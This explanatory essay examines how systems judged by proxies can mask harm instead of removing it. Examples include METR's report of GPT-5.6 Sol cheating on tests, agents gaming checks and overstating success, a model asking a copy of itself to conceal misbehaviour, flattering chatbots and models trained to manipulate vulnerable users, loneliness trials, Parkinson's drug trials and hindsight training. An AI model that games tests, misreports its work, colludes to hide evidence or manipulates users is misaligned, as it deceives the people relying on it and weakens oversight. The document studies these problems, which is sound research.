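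METR normally runs each task six times. AI models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review the flagged runs before deciding how to score them. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR (2026) reports three estimates from the same data.

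| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

As an invented example, suppose a model makes 12 attempts at very long tasks, solving three honestly, failing three and cheating on six. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if it counts as success, and 50% if the cheating runs are discarded, which leaves only six attempts. The task length at which the model succeeds half the time could therefore be below, at or above the length of these tasks.

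According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. Discarding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

None of the three rules measures what the model could have done honestly. Counting a cheating run as a failure underrates the model if it might have been able to solve the task, while counting the run as a success gives it credit for work it didn't do. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust, and relied partly on other test results from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

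### A tendency or scattered cases?

Several groups using different tasks and methods have found agents gaming their checks, and every model AISI tested tried it. The pattern is too consistent to blame on a few badly made tests or one careless developer.

There is also some evidence that training causes it. In Wen's experiment, approval of wrong answers rose after training on a flawed reward. Rogero cites a 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3's instructions conflicted with what the grading program rewarded. The model strongly favoured what the grader rewarded, and more so as training went on. We would expect this from an optimiser with a fixed budget wherever gaming the check takes less effort than doing the work.

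It is much less clear how often agents do this. Measured rates range from under 1% to 95%, and depend heavily on whether the agent can see the scoring and whether it has an honest way to succeed. Researchers also look for exploits on tasks where they expect to find them, so the highest rates can't be taken as the share of ordinary coding work that hides a fault.

There is less evidence from ordinary use. Rogero reports that Transluce, a research group, searched real coding sessions for cases where agents overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found high rates of both, and rated nearly 2% of sessions as severe. Overstating success is a form of masking, because the user is told that a fault is fixed when it isn't. Rogero's survey comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and it draws mainly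 on studies that found problems.

More capable models don't consistently cheat more. According to Rogero, Cursor found that more capable models cheated more, except among GPT models, and ImpossibleBench found the same, except among Claude models. Another benchmark, SpecBench, found less cheating in more capable models. AISI found no clear trend and suspects that the details of each model's training matter more than its capability. If so, cheating isn't an unavoidable result of greater ability, and developers may be able to reduce it.

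But a fall in detected cheating would be hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice. OpenAI also told METR that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it might worry more if a later model showed far fewer problems, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

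## Does an AI judged by how users feel mend what troubles them?

A faulty program that passes its tests will probably fail for someone later. But when people talk to a chatbot about loneliness or a quarrel, the company that runs it seldom learns what happened to their friendships, though it can easily learn whether they liked the answer and whether they came back.

### Loneliness as a signal

The psychologist John Cacioppo argued that loneliness is a warning, like hunger, thirst or physical pain. *Minority Stress and Loneliness in a Global Sample of Sexual Minority Adults* summarises his view that loneliness alerts people to an unmet need and prompts them to address it. In loneliness, the damage is a lack of the relationships a person needs, the signal is the painful feeling, and the report is an answer on a questionnaire.

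Loneliness is an imprecise measure of isolation. It depends on the relationships people want as well as those they have, so a contented hermit may not feel lonely, while an unhappily married man may feel very lonely. *Hormonal and Behavioral Consequences of Social Isolation and Loneliness* puts the correlation between isolation and loneliness at 0.3 to 0.5, which means that either one accounts for only 9% to 25% of the variation in the other.

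According to *Opposing Association of Situational and Chronic Loneliness with Interpersonal Distance*, loneliness may drive people to reconnect, but chronic loneliness can have the opposite effect, making others seem unlikely to help so that the lonely person becomes guarded.

### Bloom's argument

In his July 2025 *New Yorker* essay, "A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem," the psychologist Paul Bloom calls loneliness "a little like a toothache of the soul" (quoted in Pereira, 2025, *In the News*) and says it can push people to text a friend or show up for brunch. It can also make them try harder with the people they already know. An AI companion, a chatbot designed for friendship or romance, might relieve the loneliness and also remove the motivation to do these things.

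In *Will AI cure loneliness?*, a podcast interview with Eagleman (2025), Bloom described a further loss. People learn from each other's reactions, so someone who bores a friend with a story may tell it better next time. They can't learn this from a chatbot that responds to every story with delight. If Bloom is right, an AI companion could make its users worse company and so add to their isolation as well as hide it.

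Bloom makes an exception for people who can't act on the signal. He thinks it would be monstrous to deny a chatbot to an 80-year-old woman with dementia who lives in an institution, has no visitors and enjoys using it. He compares this to opiates, which doctors give to dying patients but would not give to a 17-year-old with a sore back. The exception fits the earlier rule that a signal is worth its pain only if it leads someone to prevent a greater loss. Bloom admits that there is no clear boundary between the two cases.

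Whether he is right about everyone else depends on what happens to both loneliness and human contact when people use a companion.

| Loneliness | Human contact | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | Comfort helps people reconnect |
| Falls | Stays the same | The companion masks isolation |
| Falls | Falls | The companion masks isolation and deepens it |
| Rises | Falls | The AI displaces people without masking the loss |

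Contact is a rough measure of the damage, since an evening with a cruel relative also counts as contact. But the first three rows would look the same in a trial that records only loneliness.

### Fifteen minutes with a companion

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) reported several such trials in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one, people rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after spending 15 minutes on an activity chosen at random.

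| Activity | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to an AI companion they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell significantly in the three groups that had a conversation and rose among people who did nothing. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the companion helped about as much as a person did, but the groups were too small to establish that. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the person could have been anywhere from about 7 points better than the companion to 6 points worse, and the whole benefit was only about 7 points. The person was also a stranger, so the comparison leaves out most of what people want from a friend.

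A second trial lasted a week. The 314 people who completed it with an AI companion talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only answered the loneliness questions. Companion users' loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after. Loneliness also fell in the comparison group, perhaps because the daily questions felt like someone checking in. The companion's advantage did not grow significantly during the week.

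Companion users' scores before each session suggest that they arrived about as lonely as the comparison group, which had no companion and scored 37.1 on the second day and 33.1 on the fifth. The sessions did relieve their loneliness, but the relief apparently wore off by the next day.

In a third trial, with 1,381 people, loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a session with the companion and by 2.1 after one with an unemotional assistant. It did not change significantly with a chatbot that could do only sums, unit conversions and grammar. The companion's users rated their sense of being heard at 70.6 out of 100, while the assistant's users rated theirs at 24.9. Feeling heard accounted for much of the difference in loneliness. Whether the companion met a need or masked it depends partly on whether feeling heard is enough or people need someone who actually hears them.

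None of these trials measured how much time people spent with others afterwards, and a single session can't show how a relationship with a human acquaintance might develop. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion. The peers had met briefly in person first, which may have helped, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. But the review also points out that a peer can introduce someone to other people.

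### Trials that also measured contact

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness and time spent with other people.

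By the end of the trial, people were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. This matches the pattern in the third row of the first table. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could have caused both changes instead, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally. But they chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused the heavy use. The random assignments give better evidence, but only about how one kind of chatbot compares with another. Among people who used it for the same amount of time, voice users were a little less lonely than text users, and personal conversations left people a little lonelier than open-ended ones. Voice users talked for longer, though, so matching people on time partly undoes the random assignment. Four of the researchers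 worked at OpenAI.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship with them. A later paper cites it as finding limited evidence of any change in well-being.

That later paper, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports the most informative trial so far, because it took AI away from its participants. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid one group to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other for one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. They asked participants about both loneliness and social contact.

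| Outcome over the two weeks | Effect of the longer break, in standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | 0.576 |

After losing ChatGPT, these users felt less lonely and saw more people. Some said they had started asking friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to an AI. If ChatGPT had been masking their loneliness, losing it should have made them feel lonelier, at least until they found other company. The results instead suggest the fourth row of the first table, where AI displaces human contact and users feel the loss without knowing its cause.

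The result provides little evidence about AI companions, because 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of their conversation topics. Participants also knew how long their break was, and those who expected it to help may have answered accordingly. The effect was also small. A fall of 0.1 standard deviations would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. When people on the longer break described their social lives, 41.5% of the answers mentioned improvement and 42.3% mentioned little or no change.

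Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Only 442 of the 625 people answered that survey, so the apparent growth in that difference may be due to who replied.

Year-long studies of AI companion users are observational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. The researchers measured involvement, in-person contact and final well-being in that same survey, so people who were already seeing less of their friends may have turned to chatbots.

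*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year to see whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. More social use of chatbots predicted greater loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. Chatbot use did not significantly predict a broader measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. The results depended on the measure, which is a reason for caution about both.

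AI companions can relieve loneliness for an hour, and using AI for everyday tasks may slightly reduce human contact. Bloom's argument predicts both effects in companion users over months, but no trial described here has shown this.

### Feeling right after a quarrel

People also talk to chatbots about their quarrels. Guilt after a quarrel can be a sign that a friendship is in trouble, and it can prompt an apology. The guilt can also be misplaced, when the other person was at fault.

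Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how flattery affects this signal by comparing an AI that flattered users and took their side with one that did not. People who used the flattering AI felt more in the right about the conflict and were less willing to try to repair it. In both experiments, they also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

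One explanation may be that the sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, as Cheng and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis. That person never rates the conversation, so if a man decides not to apologise to his sister, a survey of chatbot users will record his satisfaction but not her hurt.

This is closer to masking than anything in the loneliness trials, because people feel less discomfort and become less willing to fix its cause. However, the experiments measured only intentions, and someone who refuses to apologise at first may do so later. Agreement also isn't always flattery. A woman who blames herself for her partner's cruelty may need to hear that she did nothing wrong, and she should feel less guilty.

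The ratings are the more worrying result for developers, because anyone who chose between the two chatbots by user satisfaction, trust or return visits would choose the sycophantic one.

### Training on approval

Developers can also train models directly on users' approval. The coding and question-answering raters described earlier approved wrong answers because they could not check them in time. A user who asks for comfort, by contrast, may judge accurately whether a reply is comforting but be unable to foresee its effect on a friendship.

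*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else properly.

A made-up example shows how training can favour manipulating only vulnerable users. Suppose everyone rates an honest answer 7 out of 10, while a manipulative one gets 10 from the vulnerable 2% of users and 3 from the rest. Manipulating everyone would average 3.1, so training would discourage it. Manipulating only the vulnerable would average 7.06. That is barely better than honesty, but a thorough optimiser would still find it, and an inspector who read 20 random conversations would have a 67% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

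The simulated users limit what this experiment can show, since real people may be harder to manipulate or may complain afterwards. Companies also rarely train on user feedback alone.

OpenAI used such feedback in its training in the spring of 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update unintentionally flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

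OpenAI blamed an increase in ChatGPT's sycophancy on a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A reward can stop determining which answer scores higher even if no one removes it. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If thumbs ratings make up a share *w* of the total and the main reward makes up the rest, the honest answer gets 8 − 3*w* and the flattering one gets 6 + 3*w*. The flattering answer scores higher once thumbs ratings make up more than a third of the total.

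The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but nobody had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a sample of users and decided to release it because they rated it favourably.

The flattering version got favourable ratings in tests, but the public disliked it. Eagleman's remark in his interview with Bloom that nobody liked it is true only of the public reaction. People seem to have approved of single answers, then disliked the chatbot's personality once they had seen enough of it. A rating taken after a week might therefore have revealed the problem, but it might not reveal the subtler agreement in Cheng's experiments, where people trusted the chatbot more for taking their side.

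*OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update* reports that OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a model's release and add an early "alpha" testing phase. These changes give its testers more power to overrule good ratings, but they don't change what users reward. Cheng's results, published months after the withdrawal, suggest that users still reward flattery. Eagleman expects people to tire of it and companies to build companions that push back. Bloom agrees that companies could build them, but doubts that customers would want them.

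### The case for comfort

Cacioppo's own theory supplies the best reply to Bloom. If chronic loneliness makes people guarded and quick to expect rejection, a companion that reduces it could make them more willing to see others. The companion would resemble the painkiller that lets someone exercise a bad knee. It could also give shy people a place to practise socialising, as Eagleman suggests. Bloom, who was awkward with girls when he was young, sees the appeal but worries that some people would enjoy the practice more than socialising with other people and never move on from it.

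For some people the feeling may also be most of the harm. *A Behavioral Taxonomy of Loneliness in Humans and Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* notes that the most toxic effects often go with feeling isolated, not with preferring little company. *Toward a transdiagnostic modifier for clinically significant loneliness in psychiatry* describes loneliness as a chronic stress linked to inflammation and to disturbances in the stress hormone cortisol. If the feeling causes this strain, relieving it removes part of the damage. But most of this evidence is correlational, and 15 minutes of relief a day may be too little to affect the heart or the immune system.

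Some dangers of isolation remain even when a person feels better. A man who lives alone and is content with his chatbot still has nobody to notice if he falls in the bath.

Bloom's exception looks strong for the woman with dementia, but it has a weakness he doesn't discuss. Her son can act on her loneliness even though she can't, and he may visit less often if he hears that she is happy with her chatbot. Her complaints were a signal to him as well as to her, so someone should keep count of his visits.

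The exception is also easy to apply too broadly. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. They may have sought support because they were already unhappy, so this doesn't show that the companions harmed them. But having few friends doesn't mean being unable to make more, and many of these users could presumably still act on their loneliness.

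### Evidence that would settle it

To test Bloom's argument, researchers would randomly assign lonely people to use either an AI companion or something equally absorbing, such as a daily word game, for six months or more. They would measure loneliness on days without a session, when the immediate relief has passed, and use diaries or phone logs as well as surveys to record contact with other people. They would then take the companion away for two weeks.

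If comfort helps people reconnect, their contact with others should rise during the trial and their loneliness should stay low after they lose the companion. If they use the companion instead of reconnecting, contact should stay flat or fall, and loneliness should return afterward, perhaps worse than before. Zhao's trial suggests that any average effect may be small. With one measurement per person, a trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Repeated measurements would reduce that number.

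AI companions for people who can't seek company, such as those with advanced dementia, need a different test. It is unreasonable to expect a companion to increase these people's contact with others, so the trial should record their distress, their health and how often relatives and staff visit. If they are happier and their visitors come as often as before, the companion has done them good.

Researchers could randomly assign people who have quarrelled with someone to a flattering or a candid chatbot, then ask both parties to the quarrel a month later whether they had made up. Independent readers would first need to judge who was at fault. Without that judgement, researchers couldn't tell whether a fall in guilt meant that the chatbot had hidden a real wrong or corrected unwarranted guilt.

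## How can a judge tell removal from masking, and reward it?

Taking an AI companion away for two weeks to see whether loneliness returns is a version of a test medical researchers already use. They need it most for nervous system diseases, where a drug can ease symptoms for years while the disease continues.

Parkinson's disease kills the nerve cells that make dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to control movement. This cell loss is the damage, and slowness, stiffness and tremor are the signal. Doctors can't count the surviving cells in a living patient, so they score the symptoms on the Unified Parkinson's Disease Rating Scale, which runs from 0 to 176, where higher scores mean worse disease. The main treatment, levodopa, turns into dopamine in the brain, so it can replace some of the missing dopamine without saving any of the cells that made it.

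### Separating relief from protection

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untreated patient's score rises by 8 points every 40 weeks. One drug lowers the score by 4 points for as long as the patient takes it, but does not slow the loss of nerve cells. Another gives no relief but slows that loss, so the score rises by only 4 points. After 40 weeks, patients on either drug are 4 points better off than patients on placebo. *Pharmacology of Rasagiline, a New MAO-B Inhibitor Drug* concludes that any drug that relieves symptoms will give a false positive if researchers judge protection by a clinical score.

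In a washout trial, researchers give one group the drug and another a placebo. They then stop the drug, wait for its direct effects to wear off, and score everyone again. If the drug only relieved symptoms, the treated patients' scores fall to the level of the placebo group's. If it protected nerve cells, the treated patients still score better.

A delayed-start trial makes a similar comparison without taking anyone's drug away. One group takes the drug from the start, while the other takes a placebo first and then switches to the drug. By the end everyone should be getting the same relief, so relief can't explain any remaining difference. If the early starters are still ahead, they gained something the others couldn't get by starting later.

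| Rise in score since the start | Placebo only | Drug that only relieves symptoms | Drug that only slows the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 40 weeks | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| After 40 weeks and a short washout | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| After 80 weeks, early start | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| After 80 weeks, delayed start | 16 | 12 | 12 |

Researchers also have to check that the two groups' scores aren't still converging when a delayed-start trial ends, since the late starters might catch up a month later. According to *A New Approach to the Development of Disease‐Modifying Therapies for PD*, a positive result requires at least that the trial passes this check and that the early starters are still ahead at the end.

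### Four trials in Parkinson's disease

The DATATOP trial tested selegiline, which blocks MAO-B, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine. Patients on selegiline went longer before they needed levodopa, but the drug might have done this just by easing their symptoms. The trial therefore included a washout of four to eight weeks. McGhee, Ritchie and colleagues (2016) explain in *A review of clinical trial designs used to detect a disease-modifying effect* why this was too short. Selegiline disables the enzyme permanently, so its effect lasts until the brain has made more, and the enzyme has a half-life of 40 days.

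By that figure, only 38% of the enzyme would have returned after four weeks, and 62% after eight. If relief fades in proportion as the enzyme returns, a 4-point benefit would still be about 2.5 points after four weeks and 1.5 after eight. Researchers could easily mistake the remaining benefit for evidence that the drug had protected nerve cells. Waiting for 95% of the enzyme to return would take about 25 weeks, and *How to optimize the treatment of early stage Parkinson's disease* points out the ethical and practical problems of leaving patients untreated for so long.

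ELLDOPA tested levodopa itself. According to *Levodopa and the Progression of Parkinson's Disease*, 361 patients took a placebo or one of three doses for 40 weeks, then stopped for two weeks. The placebo group worsened more than any levodopa group, and the American Academy of Neurology announced that patients on the highest dose did best. This looks like protection, but two weeks may again have been too short for the drug's effects to wear off. McGhee and colleagues note that some patients deteriorate as soon as they stop levodopa and others only after several weeks.

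However, brain scans of 142 ELLDOPA patients suggested that levodopa was speeding up the loss of nerve cells. The scans measured a protein that carries dopamine back into these cells, and the drug might have changed the protein without harming the cells. The trial therefore left open whether levodopa slowed the disease, sped it up or did neither.

ADAGIO used a delayed start to test rasagiline, another drug that disables MAO-B. A washout would have had the same problem as in DATATOP, because *Inhibitors of MAO-A and MAO-B in Psychiatry and Neurology* reports that rasagiline's effect also lasts until the body makes new enzyme. *Controversies in Neurology* reports that the trial had 1,176 patients and two 36-week phases. Some patients took 1 mg or 2 mg a day throughout, while others took a placebo first and then one of those doses.

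At 1 mg, rasagiline met all three of the trial's main criteria for slowing the disease. At 2 mg, patients who started the drug early were not doing significantly better at the end than those who started late. It would be odd for a drug to protect nerve cells at one dose but not at twice that dose. McGhee and colleagues suggest that strong symptom relief from the higher dose may have hidden a real protective effect, but the result at 1 mg could also have been due to chance. If the researchers had tested only 1 mg, the drug would have appeared to slow the disease, and they would have had no reason to doubt that result.

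Even a clear lead for early starters has another possible explanation. TEMPO, an earlier delayed-start trial of rasagiline, found a difference of about 2 points among 404 patients. *Controversies in Neurology* argues that relief alone can't explain this difference. In response to this kind of argument, McGhee and colleagues say that early relief may spare the brain from harmful ways of compensating for missing dopamine. Early treatment would then benefit the patient permanently, even though the drug had not acted on the disease itself.

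The fourth trial, LEAP, tested levodopa using a delayed-start design. Researchers randomly assigned 445 people with early Parkinson's disease to either 80 weeks of levodopa or 40 weeks of placebo followed by 40 weeks of levodopa.

| Average change in score since the start | Early start | Delayed start |
|---|---|---|
| Week 40 | −3.1 | +2.0 |
| Week 80 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Early starters were 5.1 points ahead at week 40 but had lost that lead by week 80. The final result was compatible with effects ranging from a 1.5-point advantage for an early start to a 3.5-point disadvantage, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a 4-point advantage. The loss of the lead is close to the pattern expected from a drug that only relieves symptoms. *Long-Term Follow-Up of the LEAP Study* (2024) reports that the 321 patients who returned after five years still showed no significant difference in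 progression between the two groups.

In LEAP, 39% of the delayed group needed levodopa before week 40, which weakened the comparison by making the two groups' treatment more alike. An analysis that accounted for these early starts gave similar results, but a higher dose or a longer delay might still have made a difference.

Masking still helped these patients. The early starters moved more easily for most of a year, and the main drawback was more nausea (23.0% against 14.3% in the first phase). Withholding levodopa for fear of making the disease worse would have done patients little good.

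McGhee and colleagues reviewed 128 trials in Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease. Researchers had claimed possible or probable slowing of the disease in 38 of the 95 published trials, but the reviewers found none of these claims convincing. They recommend following patients for a long time to see whether the gap between drug and placebo keeps widening. In the invented example, the gap stays at 4 points for the relieving drug but grows from 4 to 8 for the protective drug. Only two of the 70 published trials with long follow-up formally tested for a widening gap. Such a gap doesn't prove that a drug slows the disease, since the relief it gives could grow as the symptoms get worse.

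### When scans and symptoms disagree

A judge who could measure the damage directly wouldn't have to infer it from symptoms. McGhee and colleagues found too little evidence to rely on any scan or laboratory marker to measure the damage in Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease. Joints are easier to examine, and osteoarthritis trials often measure cartilage thickness.

But structure and symptoms don't always improve together. *Disease-modifying therapeutic strategies in osteoarthritis* (Cho, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) describes MIV-711, a drug that blocks an enzyme involved in breaking down cartilage. The drug missed its main goal for knee pain, though scans showed some benefit to the cartilage and patients did somewhat better on a different pain questionnaire. Anti-NGF drugs eased pain, but some patients' joints collapsed.

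Thicker cartilage is worth having if it means fewer people will need a new knee in ten years. If it doesn't predict that or anything else patients care about, the scan is another proxy, and paying for thicker cartilage could produce it in knees that work no better. Researchers can find out only by following scanned patients until some of them need surgery.

### Four tests that work outside medicine

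The first test is to withdraw the remedy. If an antibiotic has cured a bladder infection, the infection won't return when the patient stops taking the tablets, but pain that a painkiller was hiding will. Some remedies, though, prevent damage only while people use them. If a pill shielded the liver from alcohol, the damage would resume when the drinker stopped taking it, and a judge might wrongly conclude that the pill had only masked the harm. So the judge has to check whether the old damage has reappeared or new damage has begun.

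A judge can also measure the damage in a second way that the remedy doesn't affect. If a program passes its tests, for example, the judge might run new tests that the programmer has never seen. The second measurement can fail if the remedy affects it too. In the ELLDOPA scans, levodopa may have altered the protein that the scans detected.

Waiting also helps, since masked damage often becomes apparent eventually and real repair can take time to feel. Cho and colleagues describe a trial of lorecivivint, a drug injected into arthritic knees. The trial missed its pain target at 13 weeks, but by 52 weeks patients on one of the doses were doing significantly better than those on placebo. However, people drop out in the meantime. More than a quarter of participants in the trials McGhee and colleagues reviewed didn't finish the treatment period, and those who stay may have milder disease than those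 who leave.

Finally, the judge can check how the treatment works. Levodopa supplies dopamine, so doctors would expect it to relieve symptoms even if it saved no nerve cells. But a drug with a good mechanism can still fail. GLPG1972 blocks another enzyme that breaks down cartilage, and in early studies it cut a blood marker of that breakdown by up to 53%. It then missed its main goal in a trial of 938 patients.

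Passing two tests is much better evidence that a remedy is real than passing one, provided the tests don't fail for the same reason. Suppose half of the remedies that look good are masks, and a test passes 90% of the real remedies and 30% of the masks. A remedy that passes has a 75% chance of being real. If it also passes a second, independent test of the same quality, the chance rises to 90%. But if the same masks pass both tests, the second pass doesn't raise the chance.

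### Scoring by later outcomes

A judge who can detect masking still has to reward removal. One way is to score later outcomes, because much of the masking will have worn off by then. For example, the judge could pay a clinic according to its patients' health a year after treatment instead of their pain that afternoon.

The clinic has to wait for its money, and the score becomes noisier because a year of diet, accidents and other illnesses affects it too. If this doubles the spread of patients' scores, the judge needs four times as many patients to detect the same difference between two clinics.

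Late scores also depend on who reports back. Suppose a system answers 97.5% of questions correctly, and users report every error but only one success in twenty. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge hears about 25 errors and 49 successes, so the system appears to be right only 66% of the time. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (2026) calculates this effect for four programs that recognise handwritten digits. With reporting like this, the best program looked worse than the two least accurate ones. A judge can reduce the problem by following up on a random sample of cases, but that takes staff and time.

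### Simulated hindsight

Training an AI system can take thousands of ratings, and a developer can't wait a year for each. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried simulating the later outcome. In their main task, a chatbot advises a shopper on three products, such as televisions. The shopper has to ask about details that the chatbot can already see. In ordinary training, the shopper rates the service as soon as the conversation is over. In hindsight training, a language model simulates what follows the purchase before the shopper rates the service. For example, the shopper might discover that the television lacks the 8K resolution they needed.

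Exaggerating can raise the shopper's hopes, but it can't improve the simulated television as long as the simulator doesn't see the conversation. The chatbot therefore has less to gain from exaggerating.

Liang and colleagues used a large language model to play the shopper during training and to simulate the outcomes. They scored each decision by its true value to the shopper: −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest product that did. They converted the shopper's ratings to a scale from −1 to 1. One chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an almost perfect rating of 0.97, but the true value of its advice was −0.71. With hindsight training, the rating was lower, at 0.41, but the true value was higher, at 0.18. When the chatbot's own, smaller model simulated the outcomes, the true value was still positive, at 0.12.

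They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person talked to one chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service out of 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating with hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
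| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. A developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to choose the better one.

Shopping suits this method unusually well because a television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't. Simulating how a chatbot's advice affects a marriage would be much harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect may need a more elaborate simulation. People who bought nothing learned nothing new, so their second rating couldn't reflect whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good product. Both chatbots were small and gave answers prepared in advance.

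Liang and colleagues also prove that longer hindsight brings the judge closer to the true value. If each step into the future counts for γ times as much as the one before, and rewards range from *a* to *b*, then looking *N* steps ahead leaves an error in comparing two systems of at most

γᴺ⁺¹(*b* − *a*) ÷ (1 − γ).

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible difference between two systems is 10. Looking 10 steps ahead leaves an error of up to 3.1, and looking 50 steps ahead leaves at most 0.05. The error shrinks because distant outcomes count for less. If each step is a year, liver failure in 30 years counts for only 4% as much as liver failure now, so a judge could satisfy the formula and still neglect the harm that matters most to the drinker.

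### The forecast as a second proxy

With simulated hindsight, the judge relies on the simulator instead of the shopper, but the simulator can also be wrong. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) began with a language model that accurately predicted the results of actions such as pushing an object. Researchers then trained it with a common method that learns from a judge's preferences. Although the judge was truthful, the training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occurred in those conditions. Training on actual outcomes moved no more than 1.4 points. A developer who wants accurate hindsight should therefore train the simulator on actual outcomes rather than on preferences between forecasts.

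An accurate simulator can also become less reliable as the system it judges changes. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), one model proposed ways to improve other models, and a second model predicted how well each proposal would work. Researchers carried out some of the proposals to compare the predictions with real results. Early in training, a fixed predictor did about as well as a regularly updated one, but it got worse as the proposals changed. Updating the predictor requires new real-world results, so simulation reduces the time spent waiting for them but doesn't eliminate it.

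The user's next message is a quicker source of real hindsight. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes or no and then has to repeat the instruction. The method shows the model this follow-up and compares the answer it would now give with the one it gave before. The model learns to avoid the words that look wrong in hindsight. This needs no ratings, but it can correct only the faults that users notice and mention. It may miss false reassurance, because a wrongly reassured user may just thank the chatbot.

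Other researchers want to measure effects over much longer periods. *Position* (2026) proposes that AI companies offer a mode that rewards outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) calls for ways to track how people change as they use AI, partly so that developers can optimise for good changes.

Such measures could catch harms that an immediate rating misses, but they still rely on what people report. Someone who never learns about a better choice can't regret missing it, and a chatbot could reduce regret by telling people that their bad decisions were wise. The shoppers regretted their televisions only because someone told them the truth about the resolution.

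### Making masking expensive

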